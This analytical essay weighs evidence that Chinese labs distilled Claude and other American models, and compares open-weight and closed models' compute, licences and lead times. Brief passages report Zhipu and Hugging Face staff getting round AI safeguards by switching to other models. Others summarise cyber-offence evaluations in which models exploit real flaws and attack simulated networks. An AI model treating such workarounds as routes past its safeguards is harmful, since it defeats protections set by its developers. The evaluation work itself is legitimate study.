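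Anthropic's records are good evidence that somebody sent these requests, but it is harder to prove who did. Anthropic says it identified the senders from internet addresses, request details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases confirmation from other companies, but it has not published the records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. None of this makes the counts wrong. The bigger problem is that Anthropic can count the answers it gave but can't see how much training on them improved a Chinese model.

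Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found researchers openly describing training on the outputs of American models, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers. In a November 2024 paper, for example, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

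These documents show that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but they are weaker evidence about the leading Chinese models. The projects that Reuters describes are small, and several aim at cheap models for particular jobs. The government papers encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but they contain no instruction for companies to use American models as teachers.

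### From exchanges to training data

Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected roughly 100 billion tokens by February, equivalent to ten million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Buying 100 billion output tokens would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.5.

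For post-training, 100 billion tokens is a lot. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and DeepSeek used 4.3 billion to teach its Qwen students to reason. Lambert thinks that 100 billion could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. It is very little for pre-training, though, since the K2 Team's first training stage alone used 15.1 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many. A company could therefore use 100 billion tokens of Claude's output to make its model a better coding agent, but it would still have to build the underlying model itself.

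The amount of usable text may be much smaller than these estimates, because a coding agent typically resends the whole record of its work with every request. If a job takes 50 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens, the final record holds only 50,000 tokens of text to train on. Counting the job as 50 exchanges of 10,000 tokens gives 500,000, ten times too many. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges could therefore amount to about 1.5 trillion tokens if each contained 10,000 tokens of new text, or about 150 billion if each contained 1,000.

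Some of the exchanges also had other purposes, by Anthropic's own account. Anthropic says Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up text it already had. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments and to research model designs. A developer benefits from that kind of help in the same way as any customer of a good coding agent, so counting it as distillation overstates the importance of copying.

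The February count for DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges, was so small that Interconnects called its likely effect on the company's next model negligible and suspected that a small team had sent the requests without most colleagues knowing. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, those exchanges would hold 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below what the Qwen students trained on. But those students were learning to reason at length for the first time, and DeepSeek's models could already do that. The September accusation weakens this argument because it involves 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, about 80 times as many. If that count is right, DeepSeek was doing much more than a small experiment by July 2026.

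Lambert also has a more general reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the volume. A developer uses a rival's answers mainly to start post-training, and then has "a ton of work" left before its model performs like Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It has to generate more examples with its own model, keep the good ones and train at length with reinforcement learning. Some Chinese models have told users that they are Claude, which Lambert traces to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning. These responses suggest that Claude's text got into the training data, but they don't show how much of the models' ability came from it.

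### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The most specific accusation concerns Kimi K3. On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot launched the model, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. The three agencies repeated the accusation in September, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

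Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically in a personal post, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Xian was counting from July 1, when Fable 5 supposedly became public, to July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the post and other researchers' objections that a model's output has no copyright and that the officials had given no evidence.

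Anthropic had in fact released Fable 5 on June 9, and customers could use K3 from July 16, 37 days later. Xian may have been counting from the end of a temporary American restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, which Chen and Li mention. Neither 15 nor 37 days is enough to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, but the accusation doesn't require that. Moonshot could have had a nearly finished model in June and then fine-tuned it on Fable 5's answers. The K2 Team completed all of its post-training in 13.3 days, though on a smaller model.

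Moonshot could also have begun collecting answers immediately. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Lambert still thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because of the timing. If Moonshot had trained on Fable 5's answers at the start of post-training, it would have had only weeks for everything that normally follows. If it had trained on them at the end, they would have made small changes to a model that already had most of its abilities.

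Anthropic's September report also casts doubt on the agencies' claim that Fable 5 helped to train K3. It attributes 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, but describes the campaigns as aimed at Opus models. The only attempt to copy Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which wanted the model's computer security skills. Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model when Fable's safeguards got in the way. The public evidence for the agencies' claim is weak, though they may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish.

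The case that older Claude models helped is stronger. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting 3.4 million exchanges by February, five months before K3 came out, and the agencies date Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025 at the latest. That would have left enough time for the whole process Lambert describes. Officials may have picked Fable 5 because it was Anthropic's best model, but on this timetable an older one would have been more useful to copy from.

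### The teachers listed for R1 and V3

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. But it later updated both, and it could have used many of the twelve to train the updates.

| Listed teacher | Released | Earliest DeepSeek release it could plausibly have taught |
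|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025, or R1 update of May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

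The list is possible if "V3" means every version up to December 2025, but it then contradicts the agencies' dates, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. Either those dates or some of the model names must be wrong.

The corrected dates also make the list less relevant to the most famous case, DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American companies in January 2025. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a "mini" version were available early enough for R1 to be trained on their outputs, and none of them was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model, and according to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining o1's hidden reasoning traces, but o1 isn't on the agencies' list. DeepSeek says its base model had picked up OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages.

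The list for Moonshot also includes odd entries, among them GPT-3, which was obsolete by 2025, and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to use. These entries make more sense if the list records models that Moonshot's staff had used in some way, rather than models that shaped Kimi.

The timing of Alibaba's alleged copying raises a similar problem. Anthropic says that reasoning traces from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But the exchanges in Anthropic's June letter began only on April 22, 2026, and a security researcher published test results for versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 on April 24. Those exchanges could only have helped later versions. Alibaba may have collected other answers earlier, as the agencies allege, but nobody has published a count of them.

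The overall timing doesn't support the US official's view either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, compares the two countries' best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025, though SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation". The agencies trace the campaigns back to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the lead grew during it. However, Chinese developers may well have trained on ChatGPT's answers before anyone was tracking the practice, and without the later campaigns the lead might have grown faster.

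### Students that beat their alleged teachers

In an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, the White House had made a more modest claim. It accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation but added that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). According to the memo, they only appear comparable on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost.

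The next day, the security researcher Noah Lebovic published a counterexample, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026). He compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Zhipu's GLM 5.1, which critics say Zhipu distilled from Opus 4.6. In each of ten scenarios, a model had to find and exploit a real software flaw without help. Lebovic's team had discovered the flaws itself and kept them private, so a developer couldn't have trained its model on the answers. One flaw allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, and so did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, another alleged copy.

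The test covered only ten scenarios in one field, and Lebovic doesn't claim that the Chinese models are better in general. Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 both beat GLM 5.1. The older Qwen 3.5 also did far worse than its public benchmark scores suggest, the pattern the White House described. But the results show that a distilled model need not be worse than its teacher at everything.

They also make it harder to credit distillation for everything the Chinese models can do. Imitation alone doesn't reward a student model for beating its teacher, so if Zhipu did distil Opus 4.6, it probably added something else, such as reinforcement learning on security tasks or data from other teachers. If Zhipu didn't distil Opus 4.6, GLM 5.1 is simply a strong Chinese model. Either way, Zhipu's own work probably mattered a great deal.

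### The compute gap

A shortage of chips is the main handicap that distillation might offset. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI estimates that distillation offers a several-fold saving, which would narrow such a gap but not close it.

Suppose one company has *G* times as much computing as its rival, and distillation lets the rival reach a given level of ability with *s* times less. The remaining gap is *G*/*s*. With *G* = 10, a threefold saving leaves a gap of 3.3 and a fivefold saving leaves a gap of 2. However, models improve with each multiplication of computing, not with each fixed addition, so it makes sense to compare the numbers on a logarithmic scale:

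share of the gap closed = log *s* / log *G*.

A threefold saving closes 48% of a tenfold gap by this measure, and a fivefold saving closes 70%. The US official and Epoch AI may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Distillation could help a company like MiniMax keep up more than any other single factor does and still leave it well behind. But the result depends heavily on *s*, which nobody has measured well. If *s* is 1.5, the share is only 18%. The tenfold gap also describes two small companies and may not apply to Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business.

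In some ways, a model's answers are a direct substitute for chips. The Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU hours to produce synthetic data. A company that has money but can't get enough chips can buy such data from an American developer, which does the computing. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. This would explain why companies short of chips do more copying, and why tighter chip controls might encourage it.

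But a company still needs its own chips for the base model and for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic, in defending export controls, argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Anthropic also says that China's rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models and so don't show that the controls have failed. That argument is reasonable within limits, but it is also convenient for a company that supports the controls.

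Chips seem to remain a serious constraint. Chow reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If the second charge is true, Moonshot still needed such chips even with American outputs to copy. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, and Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years because of export controls. Lambert expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than limits on distillation. Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026, according to AsiaOne.

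Copied outputs could still matter a lot. If distillation triples what Moonshot gets from each chip, losing distillation would hurt the company more than losing half its chips. Whether chips or distillation counts as the bigger cause of its progress therefore depends on how much of each it would lose.

### What the companies would do without it

The effect of distillation also depends on what a developer would use instead. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and thought that distillation mainly gives them data. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have engineers and other professionals write and assess examples. Claude's answers are a quick replacement for that work in China, which has no comparable industry. One Chinese team told Xu's group that the local suppliers it had tried were too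 unreliable to be worth the trouble.

Xu therefore expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback. Selling training data has low margins and is easy to start, so Chinese suppliers would appear once developers were willing to pay. China has plenty of human experts, but they cost more and take longer than an API, which is presumably why the developers haven't already switched to them. Developers could also distil one another's open-weight models.

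Xu's account is less convincing about who needs distillation. Xu argued, before the June accusation became public, that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on it because they lacked the data that a large technology group collects from its other businesses. Anthropic has since attributed by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, one of the largest such groups, and has also accused Xiaomi. If those accusations are right, even companies with plenty of their own data find Claude's answers useful, since records of shopping or phone use probably contain few examples of an agent fixing software.

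### Measuring the effect

An experiment could settle the size of the effect. A developer would take one base model and put it through post-training twice, with the same computing budget. One version would train on the rival's outputs and the other would not. The developer would then give the second version more computing until it matched the first:

saving = total computing needed without the outputs / total computing needed with them.

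The budget has to include reinforcement learning, because a lead gained in fine-tuning may shrink or grow in the later stages. It should also include the computing used to train the base model, since otherwise a large saving in post-training could be mistaken for a large saving overall. The tests would have to cover many fields and use problems written after the training, for the same reason Lebovic's did. Existing results don't meet these conditions. When DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model, the teacher was its own R1, the student was small and the tests were narrow.

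The accused companies could run this experiment most easily, and some have probably run parts of it, since they need to know which data are worth collecting. They have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic could also run it, using Claude as the teacher and a Chinese open-weight base model as the student. It says its research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it has released no figures. Outsiders would learn more from seeing the starting model, the number of exchanges, the computing used and the scores with and without training on those exchanges than from another count of exchanges.

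Even that result would be uncertain in one respect, because the version without Claude's outputs would still be influenced by other models. Recent base models are trained on a great deal of AI-written text from the web. The experiment would measure what a deliberate campaign adds to that influence, which is the only part Anthropic could hope to prevent.

Outsiders could instead roughly estimate the effect of copying by comparing companies after access stops. If Anthropic shuts out one group of companies, the estimate would be how much more slowly their next models improve than those of similar Chinese companies that never relied on Claude. But each company releases only a few major models a year, nobody knows for certain which ones relied on Claude, and the US government is tightening chip controls at the same time.

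## What downloadable weights give a rival that outputs do not

A company that can't buy Claude's answers can still download Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026. It can run the model without having trained one, fine-tune it and read its architecture. It can also see the model's token probabilities and activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token), and ask as many questions as its chips can handle. No supplier can take the model back, and most open-weight licences let the company train other models on the answers.

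### Running and retraining the model

The most obvious saving for a rival that downloads weights is the cost of training. Thinking Machines, an American company, released the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026. It pre-trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, and the model uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, pre-training comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that takes 7.7 million chip-hours and costs about $15 million. Staff, abandoned runs and reinforcement learning would add to the cost.

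A company that downloads Inkling doesn't have to pay to train it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists eight Nvidia H200 chips as enough to run a compressed version and sixteen for the full one. An API customer also avoids the cost of training, but usually can't become a second supplier of the same model. Five hosting companies, including Databricks and Fireworks, offered Inkling from the start.

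Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, but the developer decides which training methods to offer and keeps the weights. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, went much further with Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* explains that Cursor had a strong reason to want its own model, because it depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding agents.

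Cursor released the result, Composer 2, in March 2026. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued K2.5's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close copy of its own product.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
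| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The improvement is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which resembles the tasks it trained on. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor gives K2.5 a score of 65.1, but Moonshot reports 73.0, and by that figure Composer 2 hardly improved on K2.5. Still, Cursor was selling a model that competed with the leaders at coding without having pre-trained one of that size.

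Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch and confirmed the connection only after users found references to it. One of its executives then said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training made up the rest. But the download probably saved Cursor more than a quarter of the work, because it didn't have to design a trillion-parameter model or learn how to train one without the run failing.

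### Seeing inside the model

Anyone who downloads a model can work out its architecture from the released files. Soon after Inkling came out, the researcher Raschka published a diagram of its design and pointed out some less common choices, such as short convolutions (operations that mix each token with its neighbours) in every block. Thinking Machines had itself borrowed from an earlier release, and says that Inkling's arrangement of experts "largely follows DeepSeek-V3", including the method of keeping all the experts used about equally. It designed the attention layers differently because it found that another way of encoding a token's position worked better on long texts.

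Token probabilities and activations are useful for making a model faster as well as for teaching a student. Cursor added layers to Composer 2 that predict several tokens ahead, and trained them to match the main model's exact probabilities at every position. Cursor also generated the model's practice answers on one system and updated the weights on another, and tiny rounding differences could send the same token to different experts on the two systems. Cursor fixed this by recording which experts handled each token during generation, which an ordinary API doesn't report, and making the training system reuse those choices.

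*SparDA* (2026) starts from GLM-5.1, a 754-billion-weight model from Zhipu with a component that selects which earlier tokens to read at each step. The researchers froze GLM-5.1 and trained a small addition to predict what the next layer would select, using the model's own selector as the teacher. Those selections don't appear in GLM-5.1's answers, so a rival could not get them by buying outputs.

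Open weights also make on-policy distillation possible, because a rival can use the teacher model to score every token the student generates. This is straightforward only if both models divide text into the same tokens. If one treats "therefore" as a single token and the other splits it in two, their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because researchers can modify them, but nobody seems to have measured how much this helps at the frontier.

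### Cheap queries, permanent access and permission

A rival that downloads the weights pays only for the chips to run them. At the output speed DeepSeek reported for its servers, and $16 an hour for eight chips, a million tokens cost $0.30. At that rate, the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would cost $30,000, instead of $2.5 million at Claude's price. Kimi K3 would cost more to run because it uses nearly three times as many weights per token as DeepSeek's model, but it would still cost far less than Claude.

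Low cost matters most to a developer that doesn't yet know which data it needs. The OpenThoughts researchers, whose best teacher was the open-weight QwQ-32B, could run many experiments in 2025 without worrying that a supplier would cut them off. Running the teacher privately also hides what the rival is working on. Anthropic could describe what Alibaba and Zhipu allegedly wanted from Claude because it had their requests, but Moonshot has no record of what other companies do with their copies of K2.5.

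A supplier can stop selling answers at any time, or refuse particular requests. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Hugging Face staff asked leading closed models for help with the defence. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open GLM model, RedMonk reports.

Cursor also benefited because the model would stay available. It built its next version, Composer 2.5, on the same K2.5 checkpoint, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that this version ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Moonshot's stricter licence for K3 did not change the terms for K2.5. Cursor used K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks, as part of what Moonshot called an "authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026), but other hosts could run the same weights if that arrangement ended.

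A company that downloads a model's weights has permanent access only to that version. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, Western products built on them would keep working but fall behind. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones.

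A rival gets permission to train on a model's outputs from the licence, not from having the weights. DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 use the MIT licence, and Qwen3 uses Apache 2.0, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. Both licences put few conditions on commercial use. RedMonk warns that some otherwise open licences restrict training other models, so a rival has to read each one.

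Thinking Machines used this permission for Inkling. It began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on examples written by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. It then spent most of its post-training compute on reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the examples in Inkling's "final training phase", which is accurate if the phrase means post-training as a whole.

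| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 29.4% | 29.7% |
| The same, with tools | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.9% | 87.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.3% | 63.8% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) | 36.9% | 43.9% |
| FORTRESS (refusing harmful requests) | 54.1% | 78.0% |

Inkling roughly matched K2.5 on academic questions without tools and did much better at working in a terminal and refusing harmful requests. Imitating K2.5 can't alone explain those improvements, although other, unnamed teacher models may have contributed. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the next model's gains to improvements throughout training, including more efficient pre-training and a large run of reinforcement learning, but a company would rather credit its own work than a competitor's data. Measuring how much time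 the borrowed examples saved would require training a version of Inkling without them.

Thinking Machines could probably have bought similar examples through Moonshot's API. The important difference from Claude or GPT was legal. Sequoia Capital proposes that American frontier developers sell training rights to approved companies, perhaps for models somewhat behind their best. A rival would then have permission to train on those models' outputs without receiving the weights.

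Anthropic has accused Moonshot of collecting Claude's answers. If the accusation is right, some of what Inkling learned from K2.5 may have come from Claude. Thinking Machines would then have learned from Claude indirectly, through a model it was allowed to use, although Anthropic's terms would have barred it from doing so directly.

### What the weights leave out

The weights don't include a usable account of the training data. Inkling's model card mentions public sources, material acquired from third parties and synthetic data, but names no datasets. So a rival can continue training Inkling but can't repeat the original run with a mistake corrected.

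The weights also contain no record of failed experiments. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it found that a faster, approximate form of division made training collapse after about a hundred steps in one number format but did no harm in another. Nobody could discover this by examining the finished model. Cursor published it, but developers presumably keep many such findings to themselves.

Cursor also had to build the environments for training Composer 2, which K2.5's weights did not provide. It ran hundreds of thousands of isolated computers in each cluster, backed by a copy of its product's servers so that tools such as code search would behave realistically. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has made real users more valuable to developers, because their work shows what to train on and their reactions can serve as feedback. Cursor already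 had such users, which a new company with the same weights would lack.

Downloading a large model's weights also doesn't give a rival the skill to serve it efficiently. Even Cursor, which writes its own low-level code for Nvidia chips, used Fireworks to generate answers during reinforcement learning. A rival also needs enough chips to train and to serve many customers at once. Cursor, now called Grok Build, no longer plans to rely on someone else's base model and is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total computing.

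### DeepSeek's papers and DeepSeek's weights

Developers often publish a technical report with the weights. DeepSeek's reports have probably been worth more than its weights to a rival that trains its own models.

Sparse attention is the best-documented example. DeepSeek introduced it in an experimental model in September 2025 and used it again in the model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small "indexer" scores every earlier token using little compute, and the main attention processes only the highest-scoring ones, for instance 2,048 out of 128,000. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) traces how the idea spread. Zhipu adopted it in February 2026, and by October MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with the same method or a variant.

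Zhipu's own report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes how Zhipu trained the 744-billion-weight model itself instead of building on DeepSeek's. Zhipu used DeepSeek's indexer design and its recipe for adding an indexer to a working model, which trains the indexer alone and then the whole model with the indexer in place. The first stage took 1,000 steps of about 2.8 million tokens each, and the second took 20 billion tokens. Together they made up less than 0.1% of GLM-5's training data. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens.

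After this training, GLM-5 could handle texts of 128,000 tokens at half the GPU cost. In Zhipu's comparison on four long-text tests, it did better than the version without sparse attention on two, equally well on one and worse on one. A rival could study the finished indexer in DeepSeek's weights, but the weights don't show that DeepSeek added it to an existing model. Doing so spared both DeepSeek and Zhipu what Zhipu calls the "astronomical" cost of training from scratch.

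Zhipu still had to do its own research. On a smaller model, it tried several other ways to reduce the computation attention needs, and the simplest lost 30 points on a test with 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek had chosen its number of attention heads (units that work in parallel) to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, so Zhipu changed that too, using a third fewer heads and making each one larger.

Learning algorithms are an even clearer case, because a model's weights don't show how the developer updated them. Cursor built on K2.5's weights but trained them with a modified version of GRPO, a method DeepSeek had published. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which can exaggerate small differences. If two correct answers score 1.00 and 0.98 because one is slightly tidier, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong. Cursor therefore dropped the division.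 It also used DeepEP, software DeepSeek had published for sending tokens between experts on different chips.

Weights make a report on a model more useful because readers can run the model to check the report's claims. They also allow work like *SparDA*, which needed a model that already had sparse attention. A company that only wants to use a model gets almost nothing from a report without weights. DeepSeek publishes both weights and reports, so we can't tell from the spread of its methods exactly how much each contributed. But Zhipu trained GLM-5 from scratch, and it seems to have needed nothing from DeepSeek's weights that the report and code didn't provide.

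Copying a published design also has risks. Ding suspects that sparse attention is one reason open models have fallen further behind closed ones in 2026. He considers a task in which a model must combine information scattered through a text to work out where to look, then look there. A two-layer model with full attention can do this perfectly, but Ding proves that a model with sparse attention and a fixed number of layers can do little better than guess unless it reads many more tokens at each step.

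The proof covers an artificial task and a model that answers in one pass, while real models can write out intermediate steps. Chinese developers also have fewer chips, which could explain the gap even if the design has no flaw. Anthropic has not fallen behind, although Epoch AI's timings suggest that Claude Sonnet 5 also uses a form of attention that needs less compute.

### Three companies with the same download

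Suppose a developer releases a model just short of the frontier, and three companies download it. One has a stronger model, one has a model six months behind, and one has never trained a model.

| What the weights add | Company with a stronger model | Company six months behind | Company with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it at once | No change | Can sell a better model immediately | Has a model of its own to run |
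| Fine-tuning | Rarely worthwhile | Can build its next model on a better base | Can adapt it to a specialist field |
| Architecture | Can borrow efficiency methods | Can improve its next design | Little change |
| Probabilities and activations | Can test those methods in detail | Can score its own model's attempts | Can make a smaller, faster version |
| Queries at hardware cost | Little change | Can make training data in bulk | Saves money at high volume |
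| Permanent access | No change | Can plan a long training programme around it | Can build a product without fear of losing its supplier |
| Right to train on outputs | Useful where the open model is better | Gains a strong, lawful teacher | Can train small models for narrow tasks |

The company with no model benefits most from being able to run the weights, fine-tune them and keep them permanently. With a budget of $1 million, it couldn't come close to training Inkling. But if each H200 chip rents for $3 an hour, it can run an eight-chip server all year for about $210,000 and spend the rest on staff and fine-tuning. It would gain little from the architecture because it doesn't plan to train a model from scratch.

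The company six months behind can either sell the downloaded model or use it as a teacher for its own. Selling it lets the company catch up immediately, but any hosting company can sell the same thing. If it uses the download as a teacher, the probabilities, cheap queries and right to train on outputs matter most. Even very rich companies seem to find this worthwhile. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta used Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to train a closed model code-named Avocado. According to Kahn (2026), Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, was competitive with the leading models on many tasks in Meta's own tests but did not beat them overall.

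A company can gain from a model weaker than its own, even if its customers have no use for that model, because a low-scoring model may still contain a cheaper way of doing something. Suppose the company spends $2 billion a year on serving, 30% of it on long texts, and a published method halves the cost of serving those texts. The company saves $300 million a year, however badly the model that introduced the method does on other tests.

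The leading company may already have an equally good method, or may find that the new one doesn't suit its chips. In any case, most of the $300 million would come from the technical report. The weights would let the company's engineers find which tasks the method fails on before committing a training run to it.

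## How long a lead lasts

A lead can be measured by how long ago the leader first reached the rival's current best score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this measure to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337 on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

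The length of a lag depends on the day it is measured. Customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API on October 23, when it was 52 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. A lag grows by one day every day until the rival releases a better model. A company that releases a strong model every four months can therefore be two months behind just after a release and six months behind just before the next one.

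Release dates also hide how long each company kept its model to itself:

actual lead = lag between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay.

Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and the rival finishes an equal model in July and releases it in August. The releases are four months apart, but the rival finished its model six months later. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

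The method can only measure leads that have already ended. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index with 368 points. The data can't show how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score, which would interest a competitor more than the length of past leads.

### One model, three lags

The choice of test can change the measured length of a lead as much as the choice of date. For example, different groups compared Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with closed models in different ways. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis' general index and finds that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4.

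Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well GLM-5.2 could attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model gets five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the second, it has to break into a simulated network, called a "cyber range", without help. The main range has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours.

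| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Release of that model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' general index | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. If the second explanation is right, the seven-month lag might also apply to long tasks outside security.

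A developer can choose tests on which its model shows no lag. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Someone who saw only those 12 would conclude that K3 was ahead of Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model. But on Raschka's index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

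Open-weight models also look better on tests whose questions are public. An analysis made after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 found them 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Their developers may train harder for tests that everyone can see, or may fail to remove the questions from their training data. But some of the difference could come from how the private tests are run, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve a slightly worse version.

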